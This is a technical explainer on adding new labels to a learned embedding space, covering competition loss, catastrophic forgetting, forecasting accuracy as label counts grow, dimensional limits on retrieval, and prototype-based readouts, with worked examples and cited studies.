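# Adding new labels to a learned semantic space without losing the old ones

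## What a learned semantic space is and what adding a label does to it

A learned semantic space is a vector space in which a trained model places inputs, such as photographs, recordings or text, so that those with related meanings lie close together. Each input becomes a list of numbers, and training determines what each number stands for. Models use such spaces to assign labels, where a label is any class, word or token that the model can assign or produce. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.) The people who run these models often want to add labels later, as more training data comes in. Whether the model stays accurate on its old labels depends on which parts of it change, and on what counts as staying accurate.

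A model of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$, and the readout turns that vector into a score for each label. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, a survey of ways to add classes to image classifiers, use the commonest form of readout, a linear one. Each label $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and usually a constant $b_k$, which give the score

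$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

A function named the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} .$$

The denominator sums over every label the model may choose, so a label's probability depends on the other labels' scores as well as its own. A language model works the same way, with one output vector for every token in its vocabulary.

Another kind of readout scores labels by closeness to a prototype, a vector that stands for the label. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, took the prototype to be the mean of the label's encoded examples. If $S_k$ is the set of examples with label $k$, then

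$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad s_k = -\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2 ,$$

and the same softmax applies. The two readouts are closer relatives than they look. Multiplying out the squared distance gives $-z \cdot z + 2c_k \cdot z - c_k \cdot c_k$. The first term is the same for every label and cancels in the softmax, which leaves a linear readout with $w_k = 2c_k$ and $b_k = -c_k \cdot c_k$. The difference lies in where the weights come from. An ordinary linear readout gets them from many small training steps, a prototype readout from taking an average.

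This makes a new label easy to add, since a few examples are enough for a prototype. Snell and colleagues also built prototypes from a description of the class alone, using a second network that maps descriptions into the space. They trained an encoder on 64 classes of small photographs and tested it on 20 unseen classes. When choosing among five of those 20 classes at a time, the model was right 49.4% of the time with one example per class and 68.2% with five, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test included only unseen classes, so it doesn't show how well the model would recognize the original 64 once new classes were added.

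### A small example

Suppose an encoder maps photographs to two numbers, and the model knows three labels: cat, dog and truck. Three training photographs of dogs land at (2, 4), (3, 3.5) and (4, 4.5), so the dog prototype is their mean, (3, 4). The cat prototype is at (1, 4) and the truck prototype is at (4, 0). The encoder then maps two new photographs of dogs, placing photograph A at (2.5, 4) and photograph B at (3, 4.6). The model labels both correctly.

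Now someone adds a fourth label, wolf, with its prototype at (3, 5), and changes nothing else.

| | Probability of dog, three labels | Probability of dog, four labels | Probability of wolf | Answer with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 88% | 67% | 24% | dog |
| Photograph B | 98% | 45% | 55% | wolf |

The model now misclassifies photograph B as a wolf, although it had assigned higher confidence to B than to A. Neither B's vector nor the dog prototype has moved, but B lies at a squared distance of 0.36 from the dog prototype and only 0.16 from the wolf prototype. The border between the two labels runs halfway between their prototypes, at height 4.5, and dogs above it near B are now classified as wolves. Photographs of trucks, far away at the bottom of the space, are practically unaffected.

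Adding a label does not change the odds between old labels. For photograph B, the model favors dog over cat by about 55 to 1 both before and after wolf is added, because wolf only adds a term to the denominator. Restricted scoring, which means testing old-label items with only the old labels allowed as answers, would therefore return exactly the old results. The new label also cannot correct an old mistake. If the model mistook a dog for a cat, the cat score still exceeds the dog score. Adding a label to an otherwise unchanged model can therefore lower accuracy on items that belong to old labels, but never raise it. This loss of accuracy is called competition loss.

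### Two ways to get more labels

In practice the rest of the model often does change, and how it changes depends on the data available for training. In sequential training, the model learns the old labels first, then trains on data for the new labels with little or none of the old data. Masana and colleagues formalise this as a series of tasks, each with its own training data and its own classes, which no other task shares. While training on a task, the model can use only that task's data, plus a small store of old examples in some versions. They give several reasons for training this way: a robot has limited storage, privacy law may forbid a hospital to keep patients' data, and retraining a large model from the start is expensive.

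The alternative is to train a new model on a larger share of the dataset, including the examples already used. A first model might learn ten labels from 5,000 photographs, and its successor a hundred labels from 50,000, including the original 5,000. This is joint training, which uses the data for old and new labels together, and researchers treat it as the reference for what is attainable. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies tend to retrain periodically from scratch on all their data, despite the expense.

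Sequential training, unlike joint training, is the classic setting for catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of what a network had learned before. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the error on the current examples. If none of those examples carries an old label, mistakes on old labels don't affect the error, and the weights are adjusted only to fit the new labels. In joint training, the same mistakes raise the error, and later steps correct them. In their chapter, van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that fails to learn two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples alternate, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity.

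In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network can rapidly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. Earlier researchers knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but thought the disturbance might be mild. Hinton and colleagues had conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. They taught a network the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then taught it the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by 15 trials. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

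New labels had almost nothing to do with this collapse. The answers to the ones facts run from 2 to 10 and the answers to the twos facts from 3 to 11, so the second lesson added only one new answer, 11. Competition from that one answer cannot explain a fall to zero, so the change in the weights must be the cause.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also fell, or rose and fell, as learning went on, when it should have improved.

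Both studies used a strict criterion, counting an item as forgotten unless the output came close to the original answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn the old items. It was often very quick, so some of the knowledge had evidently survived in the weights. French adds that not all forgetting was this shallow. Later training also does not always cause this much forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after the further training that developers commonly give them. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Those models had far broader earlier training than a network trained on 17 sums.

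### Which labels may compete in the test

The measured loss also depends on which answers the test allows. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) give the example of a model that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later. In task-incremental testing, the model is told which pair an image comes from and only has to choose within that pair, such as between cat and dog. In class-incremental testing, it gets only the image and must choose among all four animals, so it has to tell cats from cows even though it never saw the two together in training. Most real uses resemble the class-incremental test. For example, *AccentCL* (2026) adds accents to a speech classifier, which must choose among all of them without being told in which round of training it learned the speaker's accent.

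Van de Ven and his co-authors ran both versions on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They split the classes at random into ten groups of ten. Final accuracy over all the groups was as follows.

| Training | Task-incremental (ten labels compete) | Class-incremental (all 100 compete) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no protection | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| Joint | 78.8% | 49.8% |

The joint row involves no sequential forgetting, yet accuracy is 29 points lower when all the labels compete. In the sequential row, the class-incremental accuracy of 7.7% is consistent with a network that recognises only the last group it studied, which could score at most 10%. The same pattern appears with handwritten digits, which the network learned two at a time. It scored 19.9%, and perfect performance on the last pair with total failure on the rest would give about 20%. But the sequentially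 trained network kept a good deal of its old learning, which the class-incremental figure alone doesn't show. With the group known, it still got 61% right on CIFAR-100, against 10% for guessing.

The two columns come from networks that were trained differently, since the task-incremental networks had only the current group's outputs switched on during training. Scoring the same model with and without that restriction gives a cleaner comparison. In all these runs, the researchers also froze the early layers of the encoder, which limited how far the space could move.

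*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) goes further and argues that most of the class-incremental drop should not be called "forgetting". A model that never saw cats and cows together never learned to separate them, so it can't have forgotten how. This is a fair point, so this report uses "forgetting" only for losses caused by changes to the model's parameters.

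### Four causes of loss

Old labels can lose accuracy for four reasons, which often act together. The first is competition, where some items move from old labels to new ones because there are more labels to choose from. The second is new-label bias, where a readout trained mostly on new labels tends to score them too high. The third is drift, where the encoder's vectors for unchanged inputs move, so old prototypes and weights no longer match them. Fourth, an old label that gets a smaller share of training can be learned less well, even when all its examples are still in the dataset.

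This list differs a little from the one in the survey by Masana and colleagues, who name weight drift, activation drift, inter-task confusion and task-recency bias. Weight drift and activation drift are the same process, measured in the weights and in the vectors those weights produce. Task-recency bias is the same as new-label bias. Inter-task confusion is the cats-and-cows problem, and it makes competition worse than after joint training. The survey has no counterpart to the smaller share, because in its setting the old labels' share drops to nothing or to a few stored examples. The smaller share matters when a dataset grows. In the example of 5,000 and then 50,000 photographs, a label with 500 photographs goes from a tenth of the training data to a hundredth, and if the number of training steps stays the same, the model trains on each of those photographs a tenth as often.

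Training can also damage the readout without adding any new label, if existing labels are rare or absent in the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models in turn while training them on new text. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output vectors of tokens that seldom appeared in that text.

### Three meanings of "no degradation"

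A claim that an extension did not harm the old labels can mean that the vectors of old inputs have not changed, that the model's answers to them have not changed, or that its average accuracy on them has not changed. People often treat these as one claim, but in the small example, photograph B kept its vector and lost its correct answer. Answers can also stay the same when vectors change. Rotating every vector and prototype in the space together by a right angle moves almost every vector but preserves all the distances, and therefore every answer. Anyone who had stored the old vectors in a search index would still have to replace them all.

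Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers on many items. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks that had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses balance, replacing one network with the other would turn about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong. The paper's term for such a change is a negative flip. Negative flips occur even when accuracy improves, and replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the much stronger ResNet-152 still produced them on 3% of images. They can also occur when a model is retrained on a larger share of the data, because the new model may start from fresh random weights. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) counts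 negative flips in models that are retrained as their set of labelled examples grows.

Whether flips matter depends on the use. For a photo archive that needs a certain overall accuracy, one correctly labelled dog may be as good as another. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowledge in a language model is different, since learning the name of one US president does not make up for losing another. They therefore count losses and gains separately. An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy on a single label. If one old label falls from 90% to 50% and four equally common ones rise from 80% to 90%, the average over the five stays at 82%.

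## How much accuracy falls simply because there are more labels

Competition is the only one of the four causes that acts when nothing in the model has changed, and its size follows a short formula. Take an item $x$ and draw a wrong label at random. Let $C_x$ be the chance that the item's right label outscores the wrong one. With $k$ labels to choose among, the right label has $k-1$ rivals, and the model gets the item right only if the right label outscores every one of them. If the rivals are independent draws, these chances multiply. Averaging over items then gives the expected accuracy with $k$ labels:

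$$E_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[C_x^{\,k-1}\right]$$

In 2008, Kay and colleagues used brain scans to identify which picture a person was looking at, and applied this reasoning to estimate how accuracy would change with more pictures. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derived a version that uses the whole distribution of $C_x$. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, proved that the two versions are the same. Both require that a label's score not depend on which other labels are present. A prototype readout on an unchanged encoder meets this condition, because each prototype comes from its own label's examples. Retraining a linear readout on all the labels violates it, because training adjusts each label's weights in response to the others.

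Suppose that $C_x$ is 0.999 for every item, so a random wrong label beats the correct one once in a thousand times. With 100 labels, the expected accuracy is $0.999^{99}$, or 90.6%. With 200 labels, it is $0.999^{199}$, or 81.9%. Adding labels has therefore lowered accuracy on the old ones by about 9 percentage points without any forgetting.

### Easy and hard items

Real items differ in difficulty, and this changes the result a great deal. The table compares the model above with one in which 90% of items are so easy that no wrong label is ever chosen, and the other 10% have a $C_x$ of 0.99. The average $C_x$ is 0.999 in both models.

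| Number of labels | All items equally hard | 90% easy, 10% hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.0% |

In the second model, the first hundred labels already cause errors on most of the hard items, so later labels cause few new errors. Two models that are equally good at choosing between two labels can therefore differ by 53 points in accuracy with a thousand labels. A test on a few labels is a poor guide to accuracy on a long list unless it also measures how much difficulty varies from item to item.

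Equal difficulty is the worst case, because raising numbers to a power and then averaging never gives less than averaging first. This sets a floor under the accuracy with more labels:

$$E_{k_2} \ge E_{k_1}^{(k_2-1)/(k_1-1)}$$

A model that is 95% accurate with 100 labels should average at least 90.2% with 200, if the new labels resemble the old ones. As a rule of thumb, doubling the number of labels at worst squares the accuracy. This lower bound falls to 59.6% for 1,000 labels and 0.6% for 10,000, so it soon becomes too low to be useful.

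Face recognition provides the longest record of real competition between labels, since each enrolled person is a label and operators keep enrolling more people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews this work. Vareto and colleagues tested galleries (sets of enrolled people) of 1,000 to 64,000 and found that each doubling in size lowered the share of correct first matches by about the same number of percentage points. Pangelinan and colleagues found that as the gallery grew, the scores of wrong matches rose while those of right matches stayed largely the same, as would be expected if competition alone were lowering accuracy.

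*Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found the same straight line with artificial features, and in one of its tests the identification rate fell below 15% at 64,000 people. The line can only be an approximation, since it would eventually pass below zero. Extending it is also risky. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) tried logarithmic lines, polynomials and exponential curves on measurements from many ways of identifying people, and all of them led to large overestimates or underestimates.

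### Forecasting accuracy with more labels

Zheng and colleagues showed that the existing scores are enough to calculate accuracy for label sets smaller than the one already tested, so no forecast is needed. Suppose the model chooses among 100 labels, and only one other label scores higher than an item's right label. The model gets the item wrong with all 100 labels, but in a random set of ten that includes the right label, the higher-scoring label is absent 90 times out of 99. The model would then get the item right 91% of the time. Repeating this calculation for every item and averaging the results gives the average accuracy at each smaller size without retraining.

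Accuracy on larger sets is harder to forecast because items that have beaten every rival so far may still differ in $C_x$. An item with $C_x = 0.99$ has a 37% chance of beating 99 rivals, and an item with $C_x = 0.99999$ almost always does, so both may look perfect in a test with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, the first has practically no chance of being right and the second has a 99% chance. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires estimating how many of the apparently perfect items are of each kind.

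Slavutsky and Benjamini compared three ways to predict accuracy with more labels. Kay and colleagues' kernel method smooths each item's wrong-label scores into a curve. It then estimates $C_x$, the chance that a wrong label scores below the right one, as the area under the curve below the right label's score. Small errors in $C_x$ grow because the formula for accuracy raises it to the power of the number of wrong labels. With 1,000 labels, a $C_x$ of 0.999 gives an expected accuracy of 36.8%, while 0.998 gives 13.5%. The regression method of Zheng and colleagues doesn't use the scores and instead fits a flexible curve to the accuracies observed with fewer labels. Slavutsky and Benjamini's own method, CleaneX, uses both the scores and the observed accuracies. A small neural network estimates $C_x$ from an item's right and wrong scores, and is trained so that its estimates, put through the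 formula, reproduce the accuracies at every size already observed.

They first tried the methods on artificial data, with labels and items represented as points in five-dimensional space. They used 100 or 500 labels to forecast the accuracy at every size up to 2,000, and repeated each test 50 times with different starting labels. CleaneX's median error was below 5 percentage points in almost all settings. They then ran three tests on real data.

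| Test | How the model scores a label | Labels observed | Labels forecast | Error of CleaneX against regression | Error of CleaneX against kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | Distance to the label's mean, 512 dimensions | 10 | 100 | 18% lower | 7% lower |
| Faces | Distance to one photograph, 128 dimensions | 200 | 1,672 | 32% lower | higher; the kernel method did better by 38% |
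| Brain decoding | Distance between predicted and measured response | 200 | 1,000 | 22% lower | 73% lower |

No method was the most accurate in every test. The errors are averages over every number of labels from two up to the target. This includes numbers the researchers had already observed, so the averages may understate the error at the target itself. Much of the error came from chance in choosing the starting labels. If those are unusually easy to tell apart, no later calculation can recover the true accuracy.

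Zheng and colleagues measured the error at the target size. In their simulations, the regression method's worst typical error was 3.2 points when going from 500 labels to 1,000, and 9.8 points when going from 500 to 10,000. Starting from 5,000 labels, it was 0.9 points for a doubling and 5.4 for a twentyfold increase. The error therefore depends on both how far ahead the forecast reaches and how many labels it starts from. Rocher and colleagues applied a two-parameter formula to 476 sets of measurements and got a typical error of 5.1 points for galleries ten times larger. An engineer who plans to double the number of labels can expect a usable forecast of the competition loss, but for a twentyfold increase the likely error may be as large as a loss that would matter.

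Such a forecast assumes that the space doesn't change. Slavutsky and Benjamini expect a space that adapts to the new labels to do better than the forecast, and suggest using the difference to measure how much it has adapted. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues with printed Telugu characters gives reason for caution. They trained three kinds of classifier from scratch for each set of characters, so none met the condition behind the formula, and compared the results with forecasts from the regression method.

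| Classifier | Accuracy, 100 labels | Accuracy, 400 labels | Forecast for 400, made from 20 | Forecast for 400, made from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 71.1% | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| Support vector machine | 75.8% | 54.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% |

Quadrupling the number of labels lowered the deep network's accuracy by half a point, which is encouraging for anyone who retrains on all the labels. Its accuracy was 2.5 points higher than the forecast made from 20 labels, but this is weak evidence that the network adapted. The same method's forecasts for the other two classifiers were 13 and 17 points too high, so an error of a few points is to be expected.

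### When the new labels are unlike the old ones

All these forecasts treat old and new labels as random draws from one large pool. This is often reasonable for faces, since the next person to enrol is much like the last. It is less reasonable for words and categories, which people choose for a purpose, often because the existing ones are too coarse.

Near-synonyms are the clearest case where the assumption fails. Suppose a model is 95% accurate with 100 labels, and someone adds a synonym for each, such as "automobile" for "car", with nearly the same vector. In about half the cases where the model used to choose the correct label, it now chooses the synonym instead. Accuracy falls to about 47.5%, while the formula predicts at least 90.2%. The size of the loss depends on the scoring, since a test that accepted either name would show hardly any.

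Zheng and colleagues note that many label sets come from dividing a domain into smaller and smaller parts, and that random draws describe such sets poorly. If a model knows "dog" and "truck" and the new labels are dog breeds, those breeds are much harder to distinguish from "dog" than the earlier labels were, while the labels most easily confused with "truck" hardly change.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, found that adding labels lowers accuracy much more on some groups of pictures than on others. CLIP is a model that places pictures and written descriptions in one space, so a label can be added by typing its name. They divided the 100 labels of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five related ones, tested each group's pictures against its own five labels, and then added the other groups' labels as competitors. They did no training between the tests, so the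 entire drop was competition loss. One version of CLIP fell from 81.2% to 57.0% on insects when all 100 labels competed. As the other labels were added, its accuracy averaged half a point lower on flowers and 21 points lower on medium-sized mammals.

Ren and colleagues also searched a large list of English nouns for the most harmful additions. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten labels include automobile and horse. Equidae is the horse family, and "bitmap" may be harmful because it describes any small digital picture. A random draw would almost never pick these three together, so a forecast based on random draws doesn't account for them. Once the new labels are known, no forecast is needed, because scoring the old test items against the new label vectors, as Ren and colleagues did, gives the competition loss directly.

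The assumption can also fail in a less visible way. An encoder trained on the old labels has been trained to separate them from one another, but not from the new ones, so its scores on the old labels may give too favourable an estimate of $C_x$. Slavutsky and Benjamini's tests on real data avoided this problem because their encoders were trained on other data. The object encoder, for example, was trained on a different collection of photographs, and the brain-decoding encoder on 750 pictures left out of the test. Their forecasting errors are therefore probably lower than those of a team that forecasts from the labels its encoder was trained on.

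### Does a space run out of room?

Two dimensions are enough for any number of labels to each score highest on some input. If the label vectors all have length 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle, an input placed exactly on its own label's vector scores highest for that label, because no other vector points in the same direction. But with 1,000 labels, neighbouring vectors are only 0.36 degrees apart, and the right label's score of 1 exceeds the next best by only 0.00002. A very small change to the input could therefore give a neighbouring label the highest score.

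Separability means only that the right label scores highest, while the margin measures how much error a correct answer can withstand. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) study search engines that place queries and documents in one space. The documents correspond to labels, and a query may have several right answers. With all vectors of length 1, they define a margin of $\gamma$ to mean that every right answer outscores every wrong one by at least $2\gamma$.

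Their limit comes from counting how many queries fit. If two queries need different answers with this margin, their vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them lie within one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the large ball has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ small ones. If there are $n$ labels and every possible set of $r$ of them must be the right answer to some query, then

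$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{r}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ labels from $n$. For a margin of 0.1, the formula gives these minimum dimensions.

| Number of labels | 1 right label | 2 right labels | 10 right labels | 100 right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 1 million | 6 | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 17 | 81 | 713 |

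The task is impossible with fewer dimensions than these, and it may need many more. Ordinary classification belongs in the first column, where the limit hardly matters because embedding models commonly have several hundred dimensions or more. The limit starts to matter when an input can have many right labels in any combination, as when users tag photographs freely or a search must return a hundred documents.

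Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show how many dimensions are enough. They find that when every set of $r$ labels must be retrievable, the best margin possible in any number of dimensions is about $1/(2\sqrt{r})$. For 100 right labels that is only 0.05, so no space can reach the margin of 0.1 in the table's last column. They then prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $r \log n$ is enough to come close to the best margin, and that when $n$ is much larger than $r$, the number must grow at least that fast.

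The proof starts from the best arrangement in an unlimited number of dimensions and projects it into fewer. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a projection can nearly preserve the lengths of a given set of vectors if the number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Bangachev and colleagues show that the margin depends only on the lengths of certain weighted averages of the label vectors. There are infinitely many of these averages, but each is close to a plain average of a limited number of label vectors, with repeats allowed. The projection therefore only has to preserve the lengths of the plain averages, and the logarithm of their number is roughly $r \log n$.

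With one right label, going from a thousand labels to a million only doubles the required dimension, because the logarithm doubles. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* found experimentally that the number of features needed to keep identification accuracy steady also grew linearly with the logarithm of the gallery size. The theorem establishes the rate of growth, but its constants are too large to determine whether 500 or 1,000 dimensions would be enough in practice.

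Even label vectors chosen at random stay well separated in 1,000 dimensions. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Among 1,000 random vectors, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.15, and among a million it is about 0.22. (The usual quick estimate for $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{4 \ln n / d}$, is a little higher, at 0.17 and 0.24.) With a million labels, an input that lies exactly on its own label's vector therefore scores 1 for that label and at most about 0.22 for any other.

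Trained models use this room poorly. Ren and colleagues found that in CLIP, the average cosine between a picture and its right description was only 0.26, compared with 0.20 across all pairs, right and wrong. The median margin between the right description and the highest-scoring wrong one was 0.005. A new label can therefore easily score higher than the right one. The space has room to keep them apart, but training has placed the vectors close together.

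### What the search experiments add

Weller and colleagues then tested the limit experimentally, using a query for every possible pair of documents, with that pair as the correct answer. They adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder or text, and added documents until training could no longer get every query right. The maximum number of documents grew roughly as the cube of the dimension. Extrapolating their curve gives 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even the largest current spaces are too small to represent every pair of documents on the web.

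But the training method appears to have set that limit. Weller and colleagues had used the InfoNCE loss, which compares the documents for each query with one another, much as a softmax compares labels. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss, which classifies each pair of query and document separately as right or wrong. The dimension needed to get every query right then stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five and hardly grew with the number of documents. Both experiments used freely adjustable vectors, so neither shows what an encoder can learn from real text.

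Weller and colleagues also built a plain-language test called LIMIT, in which documents list what invented people like and queries ask who likes a certain thing. Freely adjusted vectors can solve the small version, which has only 46 documents, in 12 dimensions. The embedding models tested had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, yet the best of them put fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly. Since the embedding models have many times the dimensions they need for the small version, they fail on it because they haven't learned where to place the vectors, although the paper presents LIMIT as evidence that dimension limits these models.

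Some uses require more than ranking the right labels highest. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) set out what a linear readout needs for increasingly strict tasks. They study models that complete facts in a database, such as which diseases a given drug treats. One important quantity is the sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which the readout can give every right label a positive score and every wrong label a negative one. For a long list of labels, their results and those of Bangachev and colleagues combine as follows.

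| What the scores must do | Dimensions, one right label | Dimensions, any set of $r$ right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right labels on top | 2 | $2r$ |
| Make right labels positive and wrong labels negative (sign rank) | 3 | $2r+1$ |
| Do so with nearly the best possible margin | proportional to $\log n$ | proportional to $r \log n$ |
| Give all right labels one score and all wrong labels another | $n-1$ | $n-1$ |

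The last row is the only one in which the dimension must grow as fast as the number of labels. This requirement matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to combine several predictions into one. Adding labels can therefore distort a model's probabilities long before it has to reduce accuracy.

### Spreading the labels evenly

The last row of the table also describes the most even arrangement of labels, the regular simplex. Three labels form an equilateral triangle in a plane, four form a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions, and $d$ dimensions can hold $d+1$ labels that are all equally far apart. The cosine between any two of $n$ label vectors in this arrangement is $-1/(n-1)$.

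*Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers* (Pernici, Bruni and colleagues, 2020) used this arrangement to reserve places for labels that don't exist yet. It fixes all the label vectors, including many spare ones, at the corners of a simplex before training, and trains only the encoder. The spare labels are in the softmax from the start, so the encoder learns to keep the old labels' inputs away from places that later labels will occupy. In an ordinary readout, by contrast, each new label pushes the old weight vectors aside, and the encoded inputs move with them.

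They tested this on CIFAR-100, adding 20 new labels at a time and mixing some stored examples of old labels into later training. The table gives final accuracy over all 100 labels for readouts with different numbers of places.

| Readout | Stored examples | 100 places | 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and evenly spread | 1,400 | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary, trainable | 1,400 | 33.8% | 33.6% |
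| Fixed and evenly spread | 5,600 | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary, trainable | 5,600 | 51.8% | 48.6% |

Reserving 900 spare places had almost no effect on the fixed readout's accuracy, but with the larger store of examples it lowered the ordinary readout's accuracy by about three points. Without spare places, the two were equally accurate. The number of stored examples made a much larger difference, about 18 points. The fixed readout had a clear advantage in one artificial test, which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each group of labels. With only 100 stored examples, it scored 81.4%, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary readout.

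Fixing the label vectors doesn't prevent drift, because the encoder still has to learn to map a new label's inputs to the vector reserved for it. The method removes one source of drift but leaves the main one, changes in the encoder, so it still depends on stored examples.

Exactly even spacing also uses many dimensions for a small gain in separation. A thousand evenly spread labels need 999 dimensions and have a cosine of $-0.001$ between each pair, while the cosines between a thousand random vectors in about as many dimensions never exceed 0.15. If a little unevenness is acceptable, the same space can hold a million labels. An even spread also loses part of what makes a space semantic, because it puts "wolf" and "truck" equally far from "dog". Pernici and colleagues chose it because they assumed no knowledge of how future labels would relate to the old ones.

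Ren and colleagues argue that CLIP would lose less accuracy from added labels if its label descriptions were more evenly spread. Their best result supports this. When they tuned the descriptions with training examples of every label, the description vectors spread more widely, and accuracy averaged 76.9% as the list grew, against 72.6% for the original CLIP. However, SLIP, a related model with almost equally well-spread descriptions but less training data, averaged only 51.1%. Adding labels also lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points, against 7.1 for CLIP. Spreading the descriptions helps only if the encoder also places each input close to the description of its correct label.

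## Adding labels to a space that is kept fixed

The simplest way to add a label is to freeze the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change, and give the label its own vector. Every input then keeps its vector, so there is no drift, and vectors already stored in a search index remain usable. Whether the model also keeps its old answers depends on the readout.

### Why comparisons between old labels survive

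In the small example, adding wolf left the odds between dog and cat unchanged. This holds for any two old labels whenever each label's score depends only on the input's vector and the label's own prototype, because adding labels doesn't change the input's vector or the old prototypes.

Now let $a$ be the model's answer to an input before the extension. After the extension, $a$ still outscores every other old label, so the answer stays the same unless a new label outscores $a$, in which case the answer becomes a new label. Deleting the new prototypes restores every old answer.

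The argument holds only if the old prototypes stay where they are. If someone averages more dog photographs into the dog prototype, the border between dog and cat moves too, perhaps for the better. Each input's vector must also stay the same, which frozen parameters don't always guarantee. *Continual Learning Without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) proposes a model whose encoder compares each input with a stored set of labelled examples before producing its vector. Users add a label by storing examples of it, without changing any parameters. But as the stored set grows, the vectors of old inputs can shift, which can change comparisons between old labels.

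### Prototypes from averages

Nearest class mean, the prototype readout of Snell and colleagues, meets these conditions and can update its prototypes one example at a time. If $c_k$ is the mean of $n$ examples, adding an example with vector $z$ changes it to $(n c_k + z)/(n+1)$. This update requires storing only a count and a mean for each label. Hayes and Kanan (2019) use it in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*. The means don't affect one another, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on the order in which the labels arrive, as Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) point out in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*

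Weight imprinting does the same thing inside a linear readout. It scales each encoded example to length 1, averages them, scales the average to length 1 and uses the result as the new label's weight vector. Without the last scaling, the new label could be chosen or rejected because of its vector's length alone, since longer weight vectors give larger scores.

Even so, new labels with few examples are at a disadvantage. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, trace this to the scaling. Suppose that a label's encoded images have length 1 and a true mean $\mu$. The average $m$ of $n$ images has an expected squared length of

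$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2}{n},$$

because the peculiarities of individual images don't fully cancel out. Dividing by this excess length lowers the label's typical score by a factor of about $\lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert m \rVert$. If $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.91 with five images and 0.999 with 500. An old label with hundreds of images therefore scores about 9% higher than an equally distinct new label with five. This is the reverse of new-label bias.

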